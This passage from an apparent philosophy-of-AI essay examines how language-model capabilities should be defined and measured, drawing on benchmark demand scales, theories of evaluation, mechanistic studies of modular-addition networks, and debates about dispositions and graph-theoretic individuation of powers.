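where d is the level of demand and k sets how steeply success falls. The model's ability is a, the level at which it succeeds half the time. To limit interference from the other scales, the researchers include a question in the curve only if none of its other demands is at a higher level.

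For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many more copies of the level 5 questions would lower the percentage below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, which illustrates the difference between a model's performance on a test and its capability.

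### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings describe what questions require, they should help predict which ones a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the questions' ratings and the model's results. They compared it with a predictor that used word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a question's words, and with a language model they trained to predict success from the question's full text.

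The table gives each predictor's average score across the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger models. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
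| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained language model at ranking questions, but they predicted the probability of success more accurately, with an average error of about 1 percentage point compared with 4. On new benchmarks, the average error was about 4 points compared with 12.

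The ratings have a clear advantage on unfamiliar tests, where prediction matters most. But with a score of 0.747, they still fail to predict many individual results. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a shortage of very hard questions in their collection.

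These predictors take the demands of each question as inputs, not the model's 18 abilities. Their success is therefore good evidence that the scales describe tasks usefully, but less direct evidence that a model has 18 corresponding capabilities.

### Whether the scales are independent

Most of the scales can be defined without reference to the others, so this approach is largely not a relational view. The description of quantitative reasoning, for example, is about working with quantities and numerical relationships, and someone who had never seen the other scales could understand it. The description of spatial reasoning is about relationships between objects.

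A few scales are less self-contained. One measures whether a system can recognise the limits of its own knowledge, which seems hard to explain without mentioning knowledge. The relational view is more plausible for capabilities like this, which concern the system's other capabilities.

Zhou and colleagues ask whether any two scales are redundant, meaning that nobody could write a question that was high on one and low on the other. They separate comprehension from expression, for example, because some tasks clearly require understanding a text but not writing one. Ratings on most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations across the 16,108 questions, which suggests that questions high on one scale and low on the other do exist.

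Two correlations were above 0.8, both involving the scale for learning and abstraction, which makes it harder to tell from these questions whether abstraction is a separate demand. The high correlations don't make the scale redundant, though, because they partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose, and even a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for exceptions.

The estimates of a model's abilities are less independent than the scales. A question that demands level 4 scientific knowledge and level 4 logical reasoning can count towards the curve for knowledge, so if the model fails it because it reasons badly, its estimated knowledge goes down. Questions that made only one demand would solve this problem, but Zhou and colleagues found very few of them.

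However, the estimates don't depend on the results of other AI models. This is an advantage over latent factors, which can change when researchers add new models to the analysis. The levels do depend loosely on what proportion of people could answer a question, but that is a relation to people rather than to the model's other capabilities.

### Why a score needs a theory

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators always have to infer capability from a benchmark score, because the score doesn't measure it directly. This inference depends on a theory of what it is to be capable, and Jo and Wilson complain that evaluators usually leave that theory unstated.

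Evaluators usually average the results, which treats every question as equally informative. Other theories take account of each question's difficulty or, for models that can choose how long to work on a problem, how much computation they use. The theories most relevant here break performance down into skills. Answering "3 + 4 − 1", for example, might require both addition and subtraction. In one common version, a model that has all the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is its chance of a slip. A model that lacks one or more of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. In another version, any one of the listed skills is enough, which suits questions that can be solved in several ways.

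Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same seven models and eight tasks. Average scores and difficulty-adjusted scores mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they could lead to different conclusions about a single model. One model got the same proportion of answers right on two tasks, but its estimated ability was higher on the task with harder questions.

The two theories that used skills gave different estimates of social reasoning from the same model answers. In the simpler theory, poor results at recommending films could only lower the estimate. The other theory added a skill for world knowledge, which the film questions also required and which influenced social reasoning. Its estimates of social reasoning were much higher because a lack of knowledge could explain the poor results.

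Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what skills they think the tasks involve and which sources of variation they have considered. They do not claim that one theory is correct, and they ask evaluators to check, where feasible, whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories.

They consider the objection that benchmarks are only rough tools for engineers, who need something quick and simple. They accept this use but point out that people often later cite the scores as evidence of scientific progress. That is a good reason to state the assumptions, though it doesn't determine which assumptions to make.

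Harding and Sharadin's theory and Jo and Wilson's treatment of prompts both start from tasks. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions in which a model does best, while Jo and Wilson, in their experiment, define capability as an average over the natural ways of phrasing each question. If a model can add under only one phrasing in ten, Harding and Sharadin would say it can add, but its average would be low. People worried about misuse will usually want to know what a model can do at its best, while people who rely on it for everyday work will care more about the average.

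### How finely to divide tasks

"Addition" could mean adding any two whole numbers, adding two-digit numbers, or adding two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. At the extreme, it could mean answering "What is 23 + 34?" and nothing else. Harding and Sharadin's analysis explains what a model needs to be able to do each of these tasks, but it doesn't determine which of them require the same capability.

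Their example of Kevin illustrates the problem. If he has memorised which vases are genuine, he lacks the general ability to detect forgeries. But if he works for an auctioneer who only shows him those vases, they say he has a more specific ability to detect forgeries there. Likewise, a model that has memorised the answers to an arithmetic test can pass it without being able to do arithmetic.

A defender of task definitions could accept all these capabilities, holding that there are as many capabilities as tasks and that their overlap is no more puzzling than Paris being part of France. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help evaluators, who test a model on some questions to learn how it will do on others. If they treat every question as a separate capability, they have no reason to expect a model that can add 23 and 34 to be able to add 24 and 34. Treating mathematics as a single capability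 would lead them to wrongly expect a model that is good at algebra to be good at geometry.

It is also not always clear whether two prompts set the same task. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, could answer most questions about months but not explicit sums modulo 12. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function that turns a query into an input for the model. An evaluator could therefore turn the query (8, 6) into "What month is six months after August?" and count "February" as 2. With this strategy, Llama appears able to add modulo 12.

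The test for trying might block this conclusion. Rewriting the month question as an explicit sum modulo 12 leaves the query (8, 6) unchanged, so a model that was trying to add modulo 12 should give the same answer, but Llama often would not. However, Harding and Sharadin also say that evaluators should consider only changes the model could encounter in use. If Llama were used in a calendar app, it might never be given such a sum, in which case the conclusion would stand.

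The underlying difficulty is that Harding and Sharadin's account allows two explanations when a model fails under one wording and succeeds under another. The evaluator can say that the first wording masked the capability, or that the changed answer proves the model was never trying to do the task. Choosing between them requires knowing how far the wording can change before the task changes too. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which changes are relevant to a task.

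### Using relations to group tasks

A relational theorist can answer that two tasks use the same capability if they have the same connections: models that do well on one do well on the other, training on one improves the other, and both contribute to the same further tasks. Adding two-digit numbers and adding three-digit numbers would probably pass this test. The month questions and explicit sums modulo 12 would probably fail it, since Llama is good at only one of them.

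Defenders of task definitions already rely on similar relations between tests. Harding and Sharadin say that a good test of an ability should agree with other tests of that ability and differ enough from tests of other abilities. The social reasoning example also supports the relational view, because what could be learned about one skill from the film questions depended on which other skills the theory included.

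One reply is that these connections are only evidence. Doctors may conclude that two patients have the same disease because their symptoms respond to the same drug, but that response isn't what makes it the same disease. Similarly, correlated scores might be evidence that two tasks require the same capability without being what makes it the same capability. This reply is sound but incomplete, because the defender still has to explain what the connections are evidence of.

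The demand scales provide a possible explanation, which is that two questions call on the same capability if they make the same kind of demand, even at different levels. Ten easy sums in one exercise are harder to get entirely right than a single one, but Zhou and colleagues give both the same rating for quantitative reasoning and rate the ten sums higher only for length. These ratings seem right, and they come from comparing the questions, without considering how the model's capabilities are related.

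But the scales don't determine how many kinds of demand there are. Zhou and colleagues check for redundancy by considering whether a question could be high on one scale and low on another. Applied strictly, this test would also separate addition from subtraction, and French history from Spanish history. They acknowledge that knowledge has endless specialities and say they settled on a few broad areas. They also report that 11 broad dimensions, or even 6 carefully chosen ones, predict success about as well as all 19 ratings, so predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer one number over another.

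A framework from Google DeepMind divides capabilities differently, listing ten cognitive abilities, according to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026). It treats reasoning and problem solving as separate, whereas Zhou and colleagues have no scale for problem solving but divide reasoning into logical, quantitative and spatial kinds.

Defenders can respond that the right division depends on the purpose. An accountant choosing software needs to know whether it can add long columns of figures, while a teacher may need to know whether it can explain each step. Harding and Sharadin take this attitude to models. They regard it as largely a matter of convention whether a component such as the word-sampling method counts as part of the model. The same attitude could be extended to capabilities, but then whether two models share a capability would depend partly on who was asking.

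The relational theorist is not clearly better off, because somebody has to decide how similar two tasks' connections must be before the tasks count as the same. Tasks can also be grouped this way only on the anchored view, since the strict view rules out any mention of tasks.

Harding and Sharadin's idea of the best explanation suggests a less arbitrary answer, which is that a capability is as broad as the range of cases over which one explanation works. If "it is adding" correctly predicts a model's behaviour for all pairs of numbers, including its characteristic errors, we don't need to posit a separate capability for each pair. If the model has memorised some sums, that explanation will fail on unfamiliar ones, and a narrower description will do better.

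This is probably the best reply for a defender of task definitions, but behaviour alone may not identify a single best explanation. Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. They suggest that evaluators may have to look inside the model to find out what it is computing.

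## Capabilities identified with an internal mechanism

The mechanistic view holds that a capability is a mechanism inside the model, or at least that the mechanism determines which capability the model has. If so, evaluators who look inside a model may find more than evidence about its capabilities. The view would also explain why a model keeps its capability to add while it is doing something else, since the mechanism that adds is still there.

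The view also makes it easier to group tasks than it was with task definitions alone. Two tasks use the same capability if the same mechanism performs both. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama's month arithmetic as the work of a single mechanism that adds in base 10. A mechanist can therefore say that Llama has a single capability to add, and look elsewhere in the model for why it fails at explicit sums modulo 12.

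### The basis of a disposition

Philosophers contrast dispositions with categorical properties, such as being round or having a certain molecular structure. In the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Rudolf Carnap, calling a vase fragile implies that it would break if dropped, while a categorical description has no such implication. The categorical property causally responsible for a disposition's manifestation is called its categorical basis. For example, a rubber band stretches because of its long polymer chains. In a neural network, the obvious candidate for this basis is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or just the weights that make up the relevant circuit.

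A thought experiment about a dead electrical wire gives one reason to think that a disposition needs a basis. A device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time, so the wire would conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead now. On Lewis's analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. The dead wire is not disposed to conduct on this analysis, because it has no such property and would conduct only by acquiring one.

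A program could read a chatbot's incoming questions and, whenever one is a sum, replace the chatbot's weights with those of a model that can add. The chatbot would pass any test of addition, but the original model can't add, because its own weights wouldn't produce the answers. Harding and Sharadin could reach the same conclusion by counting the new weights as a different model, but that already gives the system's internals a role in deciding which model has the capability.

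### Whether the disposition is its basis

Lewis's analysis requires a disposition to have some basis, but it doesn't imply that the two are identical. The main argument for identifying them is that they make the same causal contributions. Fragility helps cause a glass to break when it falls, and the glass's molecular structure makes exactly the same contribution. If properties that make all the same causal contributions are one property, fragility is the molecular structure. By the same reasoning, a model's capability to add is whatever inside it produces the sums.

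Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson rejected the first step in 1982. They held that a disposition is distinct from its basis and causes nothing, since the basis alone causes the effects. Fragility would then be the more general property of having some structure or other that would cause breakage.

David Armstrong and Mumford identified a particular glass's fragility with that glass's structure, without identifying fragility in general with any one kind of structure.

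Other philosophers think that some dispositions, perhaps those of fundamental particles, have no categorical basis. This possibility matters little for language models, because their outputs come from calculations on their weights.

### Borsboom's causal requirement

The same dispute arises in the theory of testing. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. They say their account concerns ontology, reference and causality, whereas established validity theory concentrates on epistemology, meaning and correlation. On their account, a test that correlates highly with another test must still meet both conditions to be valid.

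Borsboom's causal requirement favours the mechanistic view. If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right that a disposition causes nothing, a capability understood as a disposition cannot cause a score, but its basis, the internal mechanism, can. Someone who accepts the requirement therefore has a reason either to identify the capability with the mechanism or to reject Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's argument.

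Freiesleben objects that researchers have traced mainly narrow behaviours to mechanisms, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think language models meet the requirement. He grants that the requirement may be defensible for people, whose attributes plausibly depend on biological and cognitive mechanisms.

A defender can now cite somewhat better evidence. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small set of a model's components carries the information the model needs for a task. The researchers ran the model on one input but replaced those components' activity with the activity produced by a second input. The intervention succeeded if the output changed to suit the second input. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they tested 223 claims about circuits and certified 220, using a procedure that limits the probability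 of certifying a false claim.

These experiments show causes, which leaderboard correlations cannot. But a circuit that recalls facts is narrow, and identifying many such circuits wouldn't establish that reasoning is a single attribute. The defender could add that Borsboom requires an attribute to exist but doesn't require it to be small or confined to one part of the network. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects to find a reasoning circuit, but it makes the claim that reasoning exists harder to test.

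Borsboom's second condition also complicates the mechanistic view. Suppose two networks use different mechanisms and both answer every question correctly. The difference in mechanism causes no difference in the scores, so the test does not measure it. The test must measure something the networks share, such as how reliably their mechanisms produce the right answer. The causal account therefore requires a mechanism behind the scores, but it does not imply that every difference in mechanism is a difference in capability.

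### A table of sums and a system that adds

The strongest argument for looking inside a system comes from comparing one that has memorised its answers with one that works them out. In a simple example, one system, the table, has stored the answers to 4,050 of the 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers (counting 23 + 34 and 34 + 23 separately). The other, the adder, calculates each answer. An evaluator tests both on 500 sums, all of which happen to be in the table, and both score 100%.

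Suppose the adder and the table also give the same answers on every other test that anyone has run. Correlations then cannot distinguish them, because researchers calculate correlations from the scores alone. Yet the adder would correctly answer the half of possible sums for which the table has no answer.

Something like this happens in practice when a language model's training data included the test questions. Small networks learning modular addition can also go through a stage that resembles the table. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes this pattern, known as grokking, in which a network quickly gets every sum in its training data right but fails nearly all the others, then much later abruptly starts getting those right too. A test made only of training sums would give the same score before and after the change.

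An evaluator can usually tell that a system is a table by asking new questions. If the evaluator drew 20 sums at random from the 8,100, the chance that the table contained them all would be about one in a million. But the two systems differed before anyone drew the new questions, and an account of capabilities should explain that difference.

A relational theorist can answer that the network may also include untested relations. On the anchored view, the adder's capability would lead to right answers on the remaining 4,050 sums and the table's would not, so the two capabilities occupy different places in the network. This answer works without mentioning a mechanism.

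The strict view has fewer ways to distinguish the adder from the table, because it can use only their relations to other capabilities. One such difference might be that the adder can use its addition to multiply long numbers and the table cannot. This requires the adder to have another capability that uses addition, so there is no such difference if the two systems only produce sums. Even when there are other capabilities, they might not help. Month arithmetic, for example, needs only small sums, which a table could supply just as well.

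The mechanist can then ask what makes the untested relations true. Nobody has yet asked the adder for 71 + 18, so its past answers don't make it true that it would say 89. *Natural kinds and dispositions* (van Rooij and Schulz, 2021) develops an idea of W. V. Quine's about such cases. A sugar cube that never touches water is soluble because it belongs to the same kind as things that do dissolve. By the same reasoning, the adder would say 89 because the procedure that produced its earlier answers would also work on 71 + 18. So the relational theorist seems to depend on the mechanism while leaving it out of the account.

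This is a good argument that capabilities depend on mechanisms, but it doesn't establish that they are mechanisms. Polymer chains explain why a rubber band would stretch tomorrow, but that doesn't settle whether being elastic is the same thing as having polymer chains. A relational theorist can accept, as Lewis did, that something inside the system occupies each place in the network, and still hold that a capability is identified by its place.

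The argument also doesn't refute task definitions. If the task is to add any two two-digit numbers, the table can't do it because it doesn't contain every sum. Extending the table to cover every question in the task would remove this difference. For addition modulo 59, the table would need only 3,481 entries. It would then give the same answer to every question as a network that computes the sums.

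The systems would still respond differently to damage. Deleting one entry from the table would remove one sum, whereas reducing a Pizza network to a single circle makes it fail on whole families of sums. A mechanist can therefore insist that the complete table and the network have different capabilities. But this is much less obvious than it was for the incomplete table, because someone who only needs the right answers would have no reason to prefer either system. The original example was persuasive largely because of the new questions, and a task definition can include those.

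### One capability, several mechanisms

The main objection to identifying capabilities with mechanisms is multiple realisation, the possibility that different mechanisms underlie the same disposition. A metal rod can be elastic because of its lattice of atoms, while a rubber band is elastic because of its polymer chains. If elasticity were identical to both structures, they would be identical to each other, which they are not. The same argument applies to a complete table and a network that both add modulo 59.

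In 2023, the Clock and Pizza networks seemed to provide a real example. If a number a lies at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on its circle, the Clock finds the angle of the sum through identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

which require the network to multiply coordinates of the two inputs. In the Pizza, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the steps, the midpoint is

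cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor points at half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double the angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity that arises when the first factor is negative and turns the point to the opposite side of the centre. The network can do the rest with absolute values, which ordinary layers compute more easily than products.

Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that their two networks differed. After they isolated one circle in the supposed Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how independent the correct answer's logit was of a − b, the Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. When they varied the design between these two networks, they found sharp transitions from one algorithm to the other,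 and some networks that used neither.

### Later doubts about the Clock and the Pizza

In May 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposed that networks share an abstract algorithm for this task, but still allowed for different low-level circuits. The algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows one to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

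The exact theorem needs a modulus that factors into smaller numbers, as 91 does, so it doesn't apply to 59, which is prime. The networks instead use groups of neurons that each respond to answers close together on one circle. The right answer is the one that the groups' responses have in common. The number of circles a network needs grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the modulus.

In December 2025, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the Clock and Pizza designs learn the same algorithm. They analysed whole groups of neurons together in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. Both networks also responded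 most strongly when a was close to b, although only the Pizza design was supposed to depend on a − b. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable in this respect.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved that the Clock's representation cannot arise in the first layer if each neuron there responds to a and b through a sum of two simple waves whose phases satisfy certain symmetry conditions. They found that trained networks almost always met these conditions, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. In another design, which receives the two numbers side by side, the representation formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Since the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, they count the two as variants of one kind of representation too.

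This considerably weakens the 2023 example, so it isn't a secure case of multiple realisation. The two published networks may still differ in some ways, because a shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why they scored 0.17 and 0.85 on a measure of their logits.

He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then identified the smallest set of units that carried the answer, judged by a 90% success rate when the set's activity was swapped. This set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may use different algorithms, but some may simply spread the same calculation across more units.

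Their mathematical result is more decisive because it shows that multiple realisation does not depend on what training happens to produce. For any network with loops in its wiring and any chosen number of steps, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs after that many steps.

### What the mechanist can reply

One reply is that "elasticity" and "addition" are each loose words for several similar properties. The complete table and the computing network would then have different capabilities that people call by the same name. This reply is consistent, but it means that a pocket calculator and a language model don't share the capability to multiply.

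Identifying capabilities with internal mechanisms also makes them unstable. In one language model that He and colleagues followed through the second half of its training, the smallest circuit for a task went from two components to three and back to two. If each circuit were a separate capability, the model would have replaced one capability with another and then regained the first, even though its accuracy hardly changed. The number of components also depends on how high a success rate the researchers require, and a network's behaviour may have more than one good mechanistic explanation.

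Armstrong and Mumford's compromise avoids these results by identifying each system's capability with its own mechanism. This is attractive for questions about a single model, and it leaves something inside the model to cause the scores, as Borsboom requires. But it doesn't explain why two different mechanisms both count as addition. It also faces a difficulty within a single model, because Zhong and colleagues found networks that run several imperfect algorithms in parallel. One could call the whole collection the network's capability to add. That is natural when the algorithms correct one another's errors, but less so if each algorithm would be enough alone.

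A more promising reply is to describe the mechanism abstractly. The approximate remainder algorithm covers both the Clock and the Pizza but excludes a lookup table, so it keeps the contrast between computing and memorising. Programmers make a similar judgement when they treat two programs that store data differently as the same search procedure. But the mechanism doesn't determine how abstractly to describe it. A pocket calculator doesn't add by arranging numbers on circles, and a description general enough to include it might amount to little more than the task definition, which is that the system reliably produces the sum.

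The mechanist could instead say that to have a capability is to have some mechanism that does a certain job. This allows for multiple realisation and still gives the right result for the chatbot with borrowed weights. However, the job now identifies the capability, and specifying the job requires either a task or a place in a network. Having some such mechanism is also a general property of the kind that, according to Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, causes nothing. A mechanist who accepts this definition and keeps Borsboom's requirement has to explain how the capability, and not just the mechanism, can cause a score.

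## Can relations alone settle which capability is which?

If a mechanism counts as addition because of the job it does, we can specify that job by its place in a network. On the strict relational view, the network contains only other capabilities, so the identities of addition and multiplication depend partly on each other. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether identities can depend on each other in this way. Their debate is about the basic properties of physics, but most of their arguments concern the mutual dependence itself and apply to capabilities too.

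### Lowe's objection

An object with electric charge is disposed to experience a force when it is in an electric field. Alexander Bird argued in *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007) that all fundamental physical properties are nothing more than dispositions like this one. Philosophers call such properties pure powers. On this view, a pure power gets its identity from what it can bring about, which is always another power.

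E. J. Lowe thought that no property in such a world would have an identity at all. As Busse (2021) explains in *Asymmetry cannot solve the circularity/regress problem of property structuralism*, the objection is that if each power gets its identity from another, the chain either goes on forever or returns to where it began. Either way, no power has an identity that could fix the identities of the others. Azzano (2023), in *Individuating Powers*, quotes a comparison Lowe borrowed from Bertrand Russell, that two people can't both make a living by taking in each other's washing.

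For capabilities, the more likely problem is circularity. For example, if we identify addition and multiplication only by their relations to each other, we can't settle which capability either one is without first settling the other.

Lowe accepted some cases in which things of one kind help to identify each other. A set owes its identity to its members, which may be other sets, and a whole number owes its identity to the number before it. These chains are harmless because the first ends at the empty set and the second at 0. A pure power can't end a chain, because it is always a power to bring about something else. Lowe concluded that some properties are not powers.

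### Bird's reply

Bird answered that the whole pattern of relations fixes the identities of all the powers at once, so nobody has to follow a chain from one to the next. He used graph theory to make this precise. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, and here the nodes stand for capabilities.

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a graph's nodes that leaves the pattern of links unchanged. In symbols, if R(x, y) means that x and y are linked, a rearrangement π is an automorphism when, for every x and y, R(x, y) holds exactly if R(π(x), π(y)) does. The trivial automorphism leaves every node where it is. A graph with no other automorphism is asymmetric, and each of its nodes has a place in the pattern that no other node shares.

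A hypothetical model has exactly six capabilities, numbered 1 to 6, and two capabilities are linked if they share internal machinery. Capabilities 1 to 5 are linked in a chain, in that order, capability 6 is linked to both 3 and 4, and there are no other links. Busse illustrates Bird's reply with a graph of the same shape.

| Capability | Linked to | How many links each neighbour has |
|---|---|---|
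| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

An automorphism can only move a node to a place with the same number of links and the same kinds of neighbours. No two rows match, even ignoring the order of the numbers in the last column, so every node must stay in place. Someone who had lost the labels could therefore recover them from the links alone. For instance, capability 1 is the one whose only neighbour has exactly two links. We can identify it this way without naming any other capability or saying what any of them does.

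A symmetric relation, such as sharing machinery, can by itself distinguish multiple capabilities from one another only if there are at least six. Shackel (2011), in *The world as a graph*, points out that no simple graph with two to five nodes is asymmetric. If a model had four capabilities related only by shared machinery, at least two of them could always trade places. A one-way relation, such as being a component of something, can distinguish even two capabilities.

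### Removing one link

Removing the link between 1 and 2 leaves capability 1 with no links. Capabilities 3, 4 and 6 form a triangle, with 2 attached to 3 and 5 attached to 4. If 2 trades places with 5, and 3 with 4, the pattern stays the same. The links 2–3 and 4–5 change places, as do 3–6 and 4–6, and 3–4 still joins the same pair.

If 2 was arithmetic and 5 was translation, nothing in the pattern now makes 2, rather than 5, the arithmetical one. A strict theorist could respond that 2 and 5 have become a single capability. Tugby (2013), in *Graph-Theoretic Models of Dispositional Structures*, makes this argument about powers. If a power is only its relations, there is no reason to treat powers with the same relations as distinct. A graph that appeared symmetric would therefore reduce to a smaller, asymmetric one.

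In the example, merging 2 with 5 and 3 with 4 leaves a chain of three capabilities, with capability 1 on its own. The two ends of this chain can also trade places, so they merge too. If a capability can't be linked to itself, Shackel's result implies that the process can't stop while the model has between two and five capabilities, so it continues until only one is left. It is hard to believe that a model could lose five of its six capabilities because two of them stopped sharing machinery.

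Busse suggests that the strict theorist could instead accept that two things can have the same relational role. Mathematicians count i and −i as two numbers, although both are square roots of −1 and have exactly the same place in the structure of the complex numbers. We can refer to the pair without being able to single out either member. Likewise, the model would still have six capabilities after losing the link. This is more plausible than the collapse, but the theorist must then concede that relations don't settle which of the two is arithmetic.

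### How often networks are asymmetric

In *Asymmetric graphs* (1963), the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that the proportion of graphs with n nodes that are asymmetric approaches 1 as n grows. This seems to help the strict view, since language models presumably have far more than six capabilities.

The simplest kind of automorphism shows why size matters. Two nodes can trade places while all the others stay put only if each of the other n − 2 nodes is linked to both or to neither. If a coin toss decided every link, the chance of this for a given pair would be 1 in 2^(n − 2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average number of pairs that could trade places would be

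n(n − 1) / 2^(n − 1)

This is about 0.94 for six nodes and 0.0007 for twenty. Automorphisms that move more nodes require more coincidences and are even rarer in large graphs. Symmetry is normal in small graphs, and only 8 of the 156 possible patterns with six nodes are asymmetric.

However, the theorem counts all possible graphs equally, and there is no reason to think that training produces networks that way. The theory of human abilities that Freiesleben borrows arranges them mostly in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities under broad ones. In graph theory, a branching network with no loops is called a tree, and almost all large trees do have non-trivial automorphisms, because they nearly always contain two end points attached to the same node. If French history and Spanish history were each linked only to general historical knowledge, swapping them would leave every relation unchanged, however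 many other capabilities the model had.

Recording how strong each relation is could avoid most such ties, since two relations are rarely equally strong. But the identity of a capability might then depend on tiny differences. For example, a capability might count as knowledge of French history only because its correlation with general historical knowledge was 0.61 and not 0.60.

The result is also about typical graphs, whereas the strict view has to hold for every model developers could train. The result gives some reason to expect that many capabilities in a rich network will have unique places, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular capability will.

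### Distinctness and nature

Busse proves that if a model's network is in fact asymmetric, Bird's claim is correct in one sense. A complete list of which nodes are linked and which aren't, with variables in place of their names, is enough to deduce how many nodes there are. For example, in the six-capability network, x₁ is linked to x₂ but x₅ isn't, so x₁ and x₅ must be different nodes. The list also gives each node a description that fits no other node in the network.

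But Busse thinks Lowe was asking for something else. Philosophers use "identity" both for being one thing rather than two and for what a thing is. Whether Hesperus is Phosphorus is a question about identity in the first sense, while "Socrates is human" is about Socrates's identity in the second. Busse argues that asymmetry secures only the first kind of identity for a property, and calls the second the property's essence, or nature.

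Tugby's *Power Worlds and the Problem of Individuation* discusses a similar distinction that Lowe made in his later work. If two material objects of the same kind can never be in the same place at the same time, we can tell them apart by their paths through space. It doesn't follow that a chair's path is part of what makes it the chair it is. Similarly, if no two of a model's capabilities appeared at the same moment during training, we could tell them all apart by the order in which they appeared, but that order wouldn't show that one of them was for adding.

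Ingthorsson (2015), in *The Regress of Pure Powers Revisited*, also holds that a unique place in a web of relations makes a property distinct from others but doesn't give it a nature. He writes that "everything wants a nature but nothing provides a nature" if every property has its nature only through its relation to others.

A strict theorist can argue that nothing is missing, because a capability's complete place in the network is all there is to know about what it is. This position is reasonable for charge, since physicists know charge only by what it does, but it is much less convincing for addition. Someone who asks what addition is wants to know that it is about numbers, and they could study the whole table of six capabilities without learning that one of them is.

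Busse also objects that a pattern can guarantee that things are distinct without making them distinct. An object's mass and volume fix its density, but its density and volume also fix its mass, so the fact that some quantities fix another doesn't tell us which come first. Similarly, the pattern of links in the example guarantees that there are six capabilities, but one could just as well say that six capabilities must already exist for the pattern to exist.

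Busse considers whether a whole network could bring all its members into being together. A storyteller who begins "Once upon a time there was a king who had a daughter" creates two characters at once, without needing either in advance. But the act of telling creates them, and nothing in Bird's world corresponds to that act. Busse allows that a network of relations might come first and give rise to the powers, but then the powers would not be fundamental, which defeats Bird's purpose.

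This last point shouldn't worry anyone who holds a relational view of AI capabilities, since nobody thinks a capability like translation is a fundamental feature of the world. A model's capabilities depend on its weights, and a relational theorist can say that the weights give rise to the whole network of relations. It is still awkward that the weights would have to produce relations before there were any capabilities to relate. The obvious things for the relations to connect first are circuits and tasks, but a theorist who starts with those no longer identifies capabilities only by their relations to other capabilities.

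### Whether the explanation is circular

Azzano agrees that graph theory alone can't settle the matter, but he thinks philosophers have exaggerated the problem of circularity. He separates three complaints that they often treat as one.

One objection is that a power gets its identity from its structure, while the structure is made up of powers and gets its identity from them. Azzano calls this the direct circularity. An indirect circularity arises if the condition for being a certain power mentions that same power, as in "has such and such a place in the structure to which p belongs". Finally, a structure that explains its powers should be more fundamental than they are, yet it seems less fundamental because it is made up of them.

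He answers that facts explain things and objects don't. The empty set, for example, is a definite set, but no object makes it the set it is. It is the empty set because it has no members. So the right question about a power is which fact explains why it is that power, not which object gives it its identity.

For capability 1 in the original network, the explanation might be that it has exactly one neighbour, which has exactly two links. This fact doesn't involve a further object called "the structure", so the structure needs no identity of its own and doesn't have to be more fundamental than the capability. The fact also doesn't name any capability, which removes the remaining circularity.

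Azzano accepts that the neighbour must also be some definite capability, but denies that this is part of the explanation. Similarly, Fido couldn't be a good dog without being identical to himself, but that isn't part of why he is a good dog.

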